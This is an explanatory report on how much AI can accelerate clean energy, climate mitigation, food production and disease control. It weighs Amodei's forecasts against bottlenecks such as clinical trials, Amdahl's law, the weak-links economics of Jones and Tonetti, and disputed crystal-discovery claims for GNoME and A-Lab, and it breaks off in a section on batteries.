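# Using AI to speed up clean energy, climate mitigation, food production and disease eradication, and what limits it

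## What would it mean for AI to speed up progress on energy, climate, food and disease?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought only a human mind could do, such as reading a medical scan or writing a computer program. Researchers, companies and governments now apply it to four large problems: producing energy without fossil fuels, cutting greenhouse gas emissions, feeding everyone, and controlling infectious diseases. People had made progress on these problems before AI contributed much to any of them. Thirteen countries have eliminated malaria since 2015, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) release carried by allAfrica (2026). Solar power contributed more than any other source to growth in the world's energy supply in 2025, according to *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026), from the International Energy Agency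 (IEA), which tracks energy use for governments.

AI adds to work already under way, so anyone who claims a benefit for it needs to say how much sooner the result arrives, and compared with what.

### From discovery to adoption

A new medicine, seed or battery changes little until it has passed through five stages: discovery, testing, approval, manufacture and adoption.

Discovery is the search for something that might work. A chemist who wants a better solar cell, for example, has to choose which material to make next. Perovskites, a large family of crystals, could make solar panels cheaper and more compact if someone found a stable one that factories could easily produce. Laboratories have made less than 0.01% of the possible perovskites, according to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*. This stage is mostly thinking, because a good guess about where to look avoids many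 failed attempts.

Most of the time spent on testing goes to waiting for results. In a malaria vaccine trial, nurses vaccinate one group of children and not another, and researchers wait through the mosquito season to see which group falls ill less often. Plant breeders likewise wait for the harvest. Better analysis can make a trial smaller or end a hopeless one early, but it cannot shorten the mosquito season or the growing season.

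Approving a medicine or a power line involves several kinds of work. Officials at a medicines agency read thousands of pages of trial results, and software can plausibly speed up that reading. But approving a power line also involves hearings, which can take longer than the paperwork, and persuading the people who live along the route.

An electricity company with a permit to build still needs transformers, the devices that change the voltage between long-distance lines and homes. IEA's *Artificial intelligence* describes growing pressure on the supply of transformers as grids expand, partly to serve the data centres that run AI.

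Adoption depends mostly on persuading people and paying for delivery. A health ministry has to buy vaccine doses and pay nurses, and then parents have to bring their children to the clinic for each dose. Twenty-five countries are now rolling out malaria vaccines, but the $3.55 billion available worldwide for fighting malaria in 2025 met only 38% of the need, according to a WHO release reported by allAfrica. Better vaccine design would not close that gap, though it might narrow it by making doses cheaper.

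For energy technologies ranging from the internal combustion engine to the lithium-ion battery, the IEA found that more than 30 years passed on average between invention and first sale, and another 20 before mass uptake. If AI had halved the first period but not changed the second, mass uptake would still have taken about 35 years instead of 50. These are historical averages, and the next invention could move at a different pace. AI's own core technology, the artificial neural network, was similarly slow, taking 35 years to get from prototype to first commercial use.

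Manufacturing also requires thinking. A large battery factory can produce up to 10 billion data points a day, and the IEA expects AI models that analyse them to help engineers detect faults and bring new battery chemistries into production with less risk. The stages also affect one another. Wider sales give manufacturers experience and money, which lower prices and lead to more sales. Between 2010 and 2024, the world's yearly solar generation grew from 30 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours) to around 2,000, partly because costs fell.

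### How much sooner, and compared with what

Acceleration here means reaching a given result earlier than people would have without AI. It is measured in months or years, and is meaningful only once the result is specified. The IEA credits AI with a 45,000-fold increase in the rate at which scientists discover the three-dimensional structures of proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. That may well save years in finding the structure of one particular protein. But if the intended result is fewer deaths from tuberculosis, the gain is whatever time saving remains after testing, approval, manufacture and adoption, which can't be inferred from the 45,000-fold figure.

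The comparison needs a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the AI tool, or without the extra money. Nobody can observe this, so it has to be estimated. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) gives an example unconnected with AI. Energy-related emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2) reached a record of nearly 38.4 billion tonnes in 2025, 5% above their 2019 level. The agency estimated how much more fossil fuel the world would have burned without the solar panels, wind turbines, nuclear plants, electric cars and heat pumps added since 2019. It found that these additions avoided about 3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025, half of it through solar. Without them, emissions would have been roughly 13% above the 2019 level.

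Comparing emissions from one year to the next is a poor way to measure AI's effect, because weather and energy shocks also change them. The IEA attributes about half of the 2025 rise in emissions from burning fuel to the weather, including cold winters in rich countries and weak winds in Europe. For 2026, Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 1.9% fall in emissions from oil and attributes it mainly to the energy shock that followed the conflict with Iran. If a haulage firm installed AI route-planning in January 2026 and burned less diesel by December, it would need to rule out diesel prices as the cause before crediting the software.

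Without AI, some progress would usually still happen. An engineer would use an older tool, and if one laboratory missed a discovery, a rival might make it later. Suppose AI finds a drug in 2027 that saves 50,000 lives a year, and chemists using older methods would have found it in 2030. If the later stages of development take equally long either way, AI deserves credit for the 150,000 lives saved by having the drug three years earlier, rather than for every life the drug ever saves.

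Claims about AI can also be inflated when people confuse a tool's potential, meaning what would follow if it were widely used, with its measured effect in use. The IEA's Widespread Adoption Case estimates potential. It scales up case studies of existing AI applications to whole sectors and assumes that many of the present barriers to adoption fall. In that case, power plants could save up to $110 billion a year by 2035 through cheaper operation and maintenance, a figure that someone reading a headline could easily mistake for money already saved. The IEA did allow for regions without the necessary digital infrastructure. But the barriers it assumes will fall include unfavourable regulation, missing skills, data that companies cannot access and resistance to change, which are much of the reason adoption is slow. The agency also concedes that many of the benefits are hard to quantify beyond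 individual case studies.

### Kinds of AI

Such claims are hard to judge partly because "AI" covers very different systems. Engineers train predictive AI for one task, such as forecasting a wind farm's output or predicting a protein's shape. These models are usually small and cheap to run. The IEA notes that AI has made weather forecasts more accurate while reducing the computation they require.

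Generative AI produces text, images, code or designs, and chatbots are its most familiar form. An agent is a generative model that can use tools, such as a web browser, a programming environment or laboratory equipment, to carry out tasks with many steps. Generative models, including agents, are the main source of new demand for data centres. The IEA estimates that data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025 and, in its base case, will use about 3% in 2030. Distinguishing generative models from other AI matters when weighing AI's benefits against its drawbacks, because a small wind-forecasting model that saves fuel and a chatbot that consumes electricity are different systems, even if both are counted as "AI".

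As of December 2026, the strongest general-purpose AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. A proof is finished once someone has checked it, and a program can run the day it is written. Neither needs a harvest, a factory or a patient, so success in mathematics and software is good evidence about the discovery stage but much weaker evidence about the other four.

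Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" for systems that are more capable than top human experts in most fields and can run as very many copies at once. He expects such systems to achieve decades of progress in biology within a few years. This is a forecast, not a measured result or a study of what existing tools could do if more people used them.

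### Where the four problems stand

Clean energy and climate mitigation (cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air) overlap, but a country can advance on one without the other, for example by installing solar panels while burning as much coal as before. The world did something like this in 2025, when every major source of energy, including coal and solar, reached a record high, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy*. Electricity is further along in the shift to clean sources than energy as a whole. GreentechLead's *Renewables and Nuclear Hit 43% of Global Power Mix in 2025*, citing IEA data, reports that low-emissions sources generated 43% of electricity that year. The electricity chapter of the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) adds that generation from renewables and nuclear together grew by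 more than total generation did.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) says a temporary breach of the 1.5°C warming limit is now inevitable, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reported. The best remaining path for climate mitigation holds peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and brings it back to 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires emissions 45% below their 2025 level by 2035, according to UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The newest national pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% if governments carried them out in full.

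The UN's goal for food is to end hunger by 2030. Five UN agencies measure progress toward it in an annual report, *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (Food and Agriculture Organization, 2026), and UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026) summarizes the main results. For disease, the goal can be control, elimination or eradication. Control means an acceptable level of illness, elimination means no cases in one region, and eradication means no cases anywhere, permanently, which is much harder to achieve than a cure. This section uses malaria and tuberculosis to measure progress. The latest WHO figures are in ABC News' *Malaria cases and deaths rose in 2025 as funding gaps persisted* (2026) and Shetty's *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (2026).

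| Goal | What success would be | Scale of the problem in 2025 | Current trend | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean energy | Ample, affordable energy with little or no CO2 | Fossil fuels supplied 86% of primary energy | Record low share; coal-fired power fell about 0.5% | Carbon Brief; IEA |
| Climate mitigation | Greenhouse gas emissions 45% below 2025 by 2035 | 38.4 billion tonnes of energy-related CO2 | Up 0.4% in 2025; fossil CO2 projected to fall 0.4% in 2026 | Desdemona Despair; IEA; Global Carbon Project |
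| Food | No hunger; a healthy diet within everyone's means | 645 million people hungry; about 2.7 billion unable to afford a healthy diet | Hunger down for a third year, by nearly 14 million people | UN News; FAO |
| Disease: malaria | Control, then elimination country by country | 634,000 deaths | Up by about 6,000 on 2024 | ABC News |
| Disease: tuberculosis | New cases per head 80% below 2015 by 2030 | 1.13 million deaths | Down 4% on 2024 | Shetty |

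The 86% figure overstates how useful fossil fuels are, because roughly two-thirds of their energy escapes during combustion, as Carbon Brief points out. Energy-related CO2 is also only part of the climate problem. Including farming, deforestation and the other greenhouse gases, 2025 emissions were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2.

Whether emissions have begun a lasting decline is still uncertain. The IEA thinks global CO2 emissions might have peaked in 2025, but its latest *World Energy Outlook* still has the world on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century (Evans, 2026, *IEA*). Researchers at the Global Carbon Project are warier. They find that clean energy is not yet growing fast enough for a lasting decline, and part of the 2026 drop comes from a war.

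Tuberculosis and malaria moved in opposite directions in 2025, and efforts against both are far behind schedule. Shetty reported that new tuberculosis cases per head fell by 14% in the decade to 2025, against a target of 50%, and that funding reached 30% of the annual amount governments have targeted for 2027. Partial resistance to the main malaria treatment is now confirmed or suspected in 10 African countries, up from eight a year earlier, according to allAfrica. Malaria may therefore get worse without new tools, so a tool that only held deaths level could still do a great deal of good.

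Hunger projections show how much the choice of baseline can matter. The estimate of 645 million is the middle of a range from 608 to 696 million, which FAO's chief economist, Máximo Torero, presented at a UN briefing. Between 2022 and 2025 the number fell by about 14 million a year, and if that pace continued, some 573 million people would be hungry in 2030. UN News reported that Torero's simulations point to between 510 and 520 million. The two baselines differ by more than 50 million people. If hunger fell to 515 million, someone comparing that with the simple trend could credit a new farming app with an improvement that FAO's economists already expected.

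## How much can more intelligence speed things up when everything else stays the same?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei argued that more intelligence can stop helping when something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He argued that people trying to predict what AI will do should consider what he calls the returns to intelligence for each task, meaning how much faster or better it gets done with more or better thinking when everything else stays fixed. These returns are high for proving a theorem and almost zero for waiting for wheat to ripen.

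### Amodei's argument

Amodei assumes that powerful AI exists, and that it outperforms top experts, works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can order materials and direct experiments through a computer. He argues that building hardware and running biological experiments take too long for such systems to transform the world within days. But he can think of hundreds of problems where a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress, so he also rejects the idea that these systems would add very little.

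He then guesses at five limits on what intelligence can do. The first is the speed of the physical world, since cells grow at a fixed rate and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may also be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose among them. Some systems are chaotic, so small errors grow quickly and even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Finally, physical laws set limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

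Amodei expects these limits to constrain AI heavily at first and, except for physical laws, to loosen over time as AI is used to find ways around them. A biologist who needs live animals for an experiment today might learn the same thing from cells in a dish once AI has helped to invent the method. AI could also help to design the bigger particle accelerator or improve the clinical trial system.

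Amodei, who used to work in biology, thinks the returns to intelligence in that field are high. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of its progress. Most of these discoveries are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks they could come at least ten times as fast if the field had many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many also began as small projects that few people thought promising, so money alone doesn't explain them.

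This evidence is only suggestive. A researcher who has one big success attracts funding and good students, which also help produce a second. And biologists gained much better tools during those 25 years, including far cheaper DNA sequencing, so nobody knows how much of the delay smarter people would have avoided.

Based on the tenfold gain, Amodei forecasts that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He doesn't forecast a hundredfold gain, because a century of progress in one year would require too many animal experiments, microscopes and laboratories to work the first time. He is still open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because he thinks AI could run a huge number of projects side by side without making any one chain of experiments much shorter.

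The 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026, so it is too soon to check his forecast. It also covers only biology and medicine. He hopes for a second Green Revolution in farming and for technologies that make climate mitigation much cheaper, but gives no comparable timetable for either. He is less confident about economic development than about invention, because development depends more on people and institutions. Even for medicine, he guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

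### The arithmetic of a partly accelerated process

To use round numbers, suppose a drug takes 12 years to reach patients, with 4 years of discovery and laboratory work followed by 8 years of trials and approval. If AI makes the first stage ten times as fast, that stage takes 0.4 years and the whole process takes 8.4. Even if AI makes the first stage instant, the process still takes 8 years.

The general formula is:

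overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors. In the drug example p is one-third, so the overall speed-up is 1.43 when s is 10 and can never exceed 1.5. Raising s from 10 to infinity saves only about five more months.

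| Change | Discovery and laboratory work | Trials and approval | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 1 |
| Laboratory work 10 times as fast | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 | 1.43 |
| Laboratory work instant | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Laboratory work 10 times as fast, later stages halved | 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Laboratory work 10 times as fast, later stages cut to 1 year | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 8.6 |

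A single drug gets close to a tenfold speed-up only in the last row, so Amodei's forecast depends heavily on how long trials take. If trials and approval still took 8 years, a drug that scientists began designing on the day powerful AI arrived would reach patients near the end of the decade his forecast covers. A second drug, based on what doctors learned from the first, would reach them after that decade was over.

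Amodei does expect trials to get shorter. He argues that much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work, since researchers need a lot of patients to detect a small benefit. He is right about the statistics, since a drug with twice the effect needs roughly a quarter as many patients. He also points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks a drug that works really well could realistically take about a year from start to finish.

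In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Teslo replies that Amodei has confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. However good the drug is, a company still has to recruit patients, and their bodies need time to respond and to develop side effects. Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal test for osteoporosis drugs, and 83.7% of final-stage trials succeed, against an average of about 58% across diseases. But those trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because fractures are rare and unpredictable. Each trial costs $500 million to $1 billion, and only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

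The osteoporosis example shows that good predictions don't make trials short, but not that trials must stay as long as they are now. A drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need a smaller trial than one that prevented a third of them. Researchers would still have to wait for enough fractures among untreated patients, and for any slow side effects. The COVID-19 vaccine trials could collect cases quickly because infections were common and appeared within weeks. Amodei's one-year path is therefore much more plausible for a fast-spreading infection than for bone loss or ageing.

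### Fewer failures and more projects at once

The formula assumes a fixed list of steps, but better thinking can also remove steps, which might matter more than speeding them up. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, according to Teslo. Suppose a laboratory tests one drug at a time and each failure takes three years. On average, nine drugs will fail before one works, which takes 27 years. If AI doubled the success rate to one in five, an average of four drugs would fail first, which would take 12 years. The laboratory would save 15 years without any trial running faster, compared with only 4 years saved by instant laboratory work in the earlier example.

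In practice, many companies test drugs at the same time, so the saving in years would be smaller. With ten drugs in trials at once, the chance that at least one works is 65% at the old success rate and 89% at the new one. Choosing better drugs then mostly raises the odds of success and cuts the cost, with less effect on the wait. Running trials in parallel also takes money, clinics and patients, which intelligence alone doesn't supply.

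Running more projects produces more results, but the first result does not come much sooner. A company that used AI to start ten times as many projects, each taking 8.4 years, might end up with ten times as many drugs, but patients would still wait 8.4 years for the first one. The number of discoveries per decade could therefore rise tenfold without a similar reduction in the wait for a particular drug, such as one for tuberculosis.

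### What if AI keeps getting smarter?

Critics who expect more from AI than Amodei object that he treats its abilities as more or less fixed. They argue that if AI can outperform the best human scientists, it can presumably design better AI, and within a few years the systems could be far beyond a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei replies in a footnote that AI probably will build better AI, but that this will affect other sciences less than people imagine, because the other limits will matter more and more.

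In the formula, this disagreement is about whether smarter AI can raise p, the share of the work that AI can speed up. In the drug example, making AI a thousand times faster at laboratory work instead of ten times barely changes the total, because p is still one-third. But if smarter AI raised p to 0.9, even a tenfold speed-up of that share would cut the total from 12 years to 2.3. So the critics are right only if smarter AI can replace waiting with computation, for instance by simulating a cell so accurately that nobody needs to grow it.

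Transformer's *Why AI Won't Cure Cancer Anytime Soon* is sceptical, but it also mockingly sets out the reply it expects, which is that billions of superintelligent systems with armies of robots would design better experiments, need fewer measurements and simulate the measurements they couldn't make. A reader replying to Teslo on Asimov Press makes the related point that today's slow trials seem less relevant if a century of science really does arrive in a decade.

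This argument has some merit. Nobody has ever applied that much thought to a scientific problem, so it is hard to be sure which delays are unavoidable. But the simulations would first have to be built. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, McCarty notes that biologists can't reliably predict whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a plant gene, so they have to try it. More than a hundred scientists are working towards a "virtual cell" that could answer such questions on a computer, but McCarty thinks they will first need much better measurements of real cells.

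Those measurements are slow to collect. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. McCarty thinks biologists can speed this work up. The standard laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, doubles every 20 minutes, while a species from a salt marsh in Georgia doubles every 9.4 minutes, and faster growth could take a day or two off many experiments. Cheaper DNA would also help, but its price has not fallen since 2020. If McCarty is right, p will rise, but for some years it will rise only as fast as laboratory work allows, until simulation can replace that work.

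### Weak links

Economists have a more general version of the same idea. A hospital with a perfect system for diagnosing malaria but no nurses will not treat many people. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call scarce tasks, such as nursing here, "weak links" and model the whole economy around them.

Their key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and infinite amounts of some tasks still leave total output finite. Suppose that AI makes a set of tasks infinitely productive, and that those tasks account for a share c of the economy's costs. Output then rises by a factor of:

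(1 / (1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, this becomes 1/(1 − c), which is Amdahl's law with an infinite speedup. If c is one-third, output rises to 1.5 times its original level, the same as the limit in the drug example. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the weak links limit output more. Infinitely productive AI doing a third of the economy's work, roughly half of what people are now paid to do, would then raise output by less than a fifth. Software is about 2% of the US economy, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1%.

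These results depend heavily on σ. At 0.75, the same third of the economy would multiply output by 3.4. The gains also grow as fewer weak links remain. With σ at 0.3, infinitely productive machines doing 95% of tasks would multiply output by about 3.6.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite incomes are a sign that the model has broken down, but even in this extreme case the speedup takes decades.

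The simulations depend on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool how much work machines had taken over in the past, and they call the measurement "heroic". In their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across private business. If ChatGPT's rate of automation is twice the true rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

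Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that the model assumes a fixed set of tasks, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti do allow for new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

Disease control shows why new methods matter. Faster computing won't get parents to return to the clinic for each dose of a vaccine, but a single-dose vaccine would make the return visits unnecessary. Amodei makes this point about malaria, and it is a good argument that invention can make delivery easier. The single-dose vaccine would still need its own trials.

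In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. Both accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about how many tasks AI will be able to do, how soon, and how well the remaining tasks can be avoided.

### Mathematics and the choice of experiments

Research in mathematics doesn't involve waiting for harvests or patients, so p is close to 1, and thousands of copies of an AI system can try different approaches at once. The framework therefore predicts that AI should make fast progress here, and so far it has. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes AI as solving extremely complex open problems "at a remarkable clip". Amodei and the economists would both have expected this, so it doesn't settle their disagreement about medicine or energy.

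Research that relies on experiments is a better test. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can do matrix calculations very quickly, but people must still decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. This helps explain why, as Jones also notes, desktop computer owners are not 100 million times more productive than people were in the 1970s, even though they have 100 million times more transistors. If AI could also choose the hypotheses, that would remove one weak link.

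*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability using eight problems in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each run was limited to 40 hours of computing on one chip, with one experiment at a time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

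The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts, typically reaching the same score in less than half the computing time. The uncertainty is large because there were only eight problems (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how long they took, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

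Jaffe and Sherburn also came close to measuring returns to intelligence directly. They made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments with the same budget for experiments. Its efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.4, although the confidence interval includes no gain, and its total cost rose by 53%.

None of the 540 final AI submissions that were classified contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the absence may reflect the short, well-defined problems as much as the models' inability to invent. When the scoring rule was hidden on four of the problems, Opus 5.0 went from slightly better than the best human attempts to about half as efficient. The comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the humans had seen the rule, and with four problems the drop could be chance. But this result is more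 worrying than the lack of new components, because scientists rarely have a clear score for judging whether they are on the right track.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem. Hall and Myers tested this in political science and found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

TasteVal is encouraging for wet laboratories, where people work with cells and chemicals, because it shows that AI can save waiting time without making any single experiment faster. If the factor of 2.3 applied to all 4 years of laboratory work in the drug example, they would shrink to 1.7 and the whole path to 9.7 years, but nobody has shown that it does. Scoring a TasteVal result typically took under ten minutes and involved little random variation, whereas biological results are often hard to repeat. McCarty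 quotes a researcher whose team took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining their experiment. The strongest human experts in TasteVal began by measuring how much results varied by chance, while one of the best models rarely repeated an experiment to check, a habit that would do more damage in a biology laboratory. But each unnecessary experiment that AI avoided there could save a week instead of an hour.

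TasteVal is much weaker evidence about power plants. An electricity company can't build forty versions of a plant and keep the best one, and choosing experiments well won't get it a permit or a transformer any sooner. The skill could help earlier, when engineers decide which materials and designs to test, but testing whether a battery or reactor part lasts for decades can itself take years.

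## Can AI find better energy technologies sooner?

Many energy technologies would improve with better materials. In a solid-state battery, for example, lithium ions travel between the electrodes through a solid instead of a liquid. Such batteries could be safer and store more energy for their size, but the solids found so far generally conduct ions less well than liquids do. Chemists can't try every possible crystal because there are far too many.

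AI has had some success in controlling the very hot gas used in fusion and in finding where to drill for geothermal energy, but the largest and most fiercely disputed claims concern crystals.

### How AI searches for crystals

A search for new materials usually starts by checking which candidates are stable. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. Researchers can estimate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximation to the quantum mechanics of electrons, but DFT takes too much computation to run on billions of candidates. They therefore train a model to predict DFT's results and run DFT only on the most promising candidates.

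Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind first trained a system called GNoME on about 69,000 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database of calculations (*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, 2023). They then generated more than a billion candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, used GNoME to pick the promising ones, checked those with density functional theory (DFT) and added the results to the training data. After six rounds, more than 80% of the crystals GNoME picked passed the DFT check, compared with less than 6% at the start.

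The search produced 2.2 million crystal structures that looked stable when compared with those in earlier databases. When the new structures were also compared with one another, 381,000 still looked stable. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals.

All of this work was computational. The main laboratory evidence is that 736 of GNoME's structures matched crystals that experimenters had made without its help. These matches are decent evidence that the method picks out real compounds, but they don't show that it speeds up discovery.

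### Are the crystals new?

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) looked for GNoME compounds that were novel, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any. They picked ten entries at random and found that all ten were based on known structures. About a tenth of the list contains highly radioactive elements such as actinium, which is so scarce that a tonne of uranium yields less than a milligram.

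Their more serious objection is that the calculations ignore disorder. Terbium and samarium atoms are so alike that in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random over the same positions. But DFT calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero and a small repeating pattern, so they give each element its own positions. A slight variation on a known compound can then look like a new crystal. Cheetham and Seshadri found signs of this throughout the list. About 34% of GNoME's structures fall into its four most common symmetry types, all of which lack a centre of symmetry. Such types are rare among crystals that people have made.

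DeepMind stood by its claims, 404 Media reported. Later analyses partly support both sides. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) compared GNoME's structures with 55 other sources and found matches for only 3.3%. Plain duplicates therefore seem rare, although this kind of matching can miss a known compound that DFT has artificially ordered. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) checked 5,000 released entries against formulas that experimenters have reported since 1980. Only 3.6% used a set of elements found in those formulas, but 76.8% used familiar proportions, so GNoME mostly put new combinations of elements into ordinary structures.

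A list ten times as long could still be valuable if its entries were real, because Cheetham and Seshadri themselves point out that most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring compounds that chemists already knew. Since nobody has made these crystals yet, it is fairer to judge them by whether they can be made than by whether they are useful.

### Making them

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues built the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, to close the gap between predicting new materials and making them (*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, 2023). Models trained on published recipes choose the ingredients and the temperature. Robot arms mix the powders, heat them and move the product to an X-ray machine, and other models use the scattered X-rays to identify which crystals have formed. If less than half of the product is the intended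 compound, an algorithm proposes another recipe.

The A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, and the original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 was new, mostly because the samples were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals. In January 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* that lowered the count to 36 of 57. They judged four of the earlier successes inconclusive and removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also explained that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

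The corrected paper is therefore good evidence that robots can choose and carry out recipes quickly, but very weak evidence that they have discovered anything. Only 30% of the recipes produced their target. The A-Lab never made 17 of its targets, 11 of them because of slow reactions. The researchers then made two of those 11 by regrinding the powder by hand and heating it to a higher temperature.

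Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They took 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so, melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, and counted a success only if the predicted ordered crystal formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Eight of the 34 formed an ordered structure from the databases. Three of those eight turned out to be already known, and three were new compounds by the strict standard.

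The team also gathered earlier tests, whose success rates varied widely. Gautier and colleagues made nearly everything they tried, but they tried only one chemical family, which chemists understand well. Narayan and colleagues made none of the sulfides and selenides on their list. Prein and colleagues made 7 of 16 compounds, but others had already reported six of those seven.

| Test | Compounds attempted | Formed | Not reported before |
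|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| A-Lab, as corrected | 57 | 36, including partly disordered versions | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 on the strict standard |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |

These experiments tested databases and the experimenters' own calculations as well as AI, so they don't give a success rate for GNoME. But AI systems learn from these databases, which are unreliable. Of the 31 compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues found in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

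Better filtering of targets may help a lot. Di Gianluca and colleagues found 11 targets with a low predicted risk of disorder, a favourable energy and no vibrations that would pull the crystal apart. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. But they chose these criteria after seeing which samples had failed, so the criteria need testing on compounds that nobody has tried.

AI agents have begun to do some of this filtering. In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to a database of about 15 million DFT calculations, a map of possible reactions and the scientific literature, and asked it for a cheap, non-toxic solar-cell material that nobody had tried in a cell. The search took 4 minutes and 20 seconds. The agent dropped its first choice because the best reaction for making that material would release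 so little energy that a disordered alloy would probably form instead, which is how many of Di Gianluca's samples failed. It then settled on a compound of strontium, zinc and phosphorus that chemists had made only once, in 2011, with half of the zinc positions empty.

Further calculations supported the agent's estimate of how the compound would absorb light, but nobody has yet reported making the cell. Each answer also came from a single run. The reaction map has to be supplemented with a lot of chemical knowledge. When Pires and colleagues ranked recipes by the energy they release, the ranking did worse than chance at identifying the ingredients experimenters had used. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that AI has to be combined with deep chemical insight because data on materials are scarce and making them is complicated.

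### Batteries and solar cells

In research on solid electrolytes, the solids that carry the ions in a solid-state battery, prediction and measurement can be far apart. *Harnessing AtomisticSkills for Agentic Atomistic Research* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposed two previously unreported compounds of lithium and erbium. In simulation, the better one has a conductivity of 63.4 millisiemens per centimetre, which would be outstanding if experiments confirmed it.

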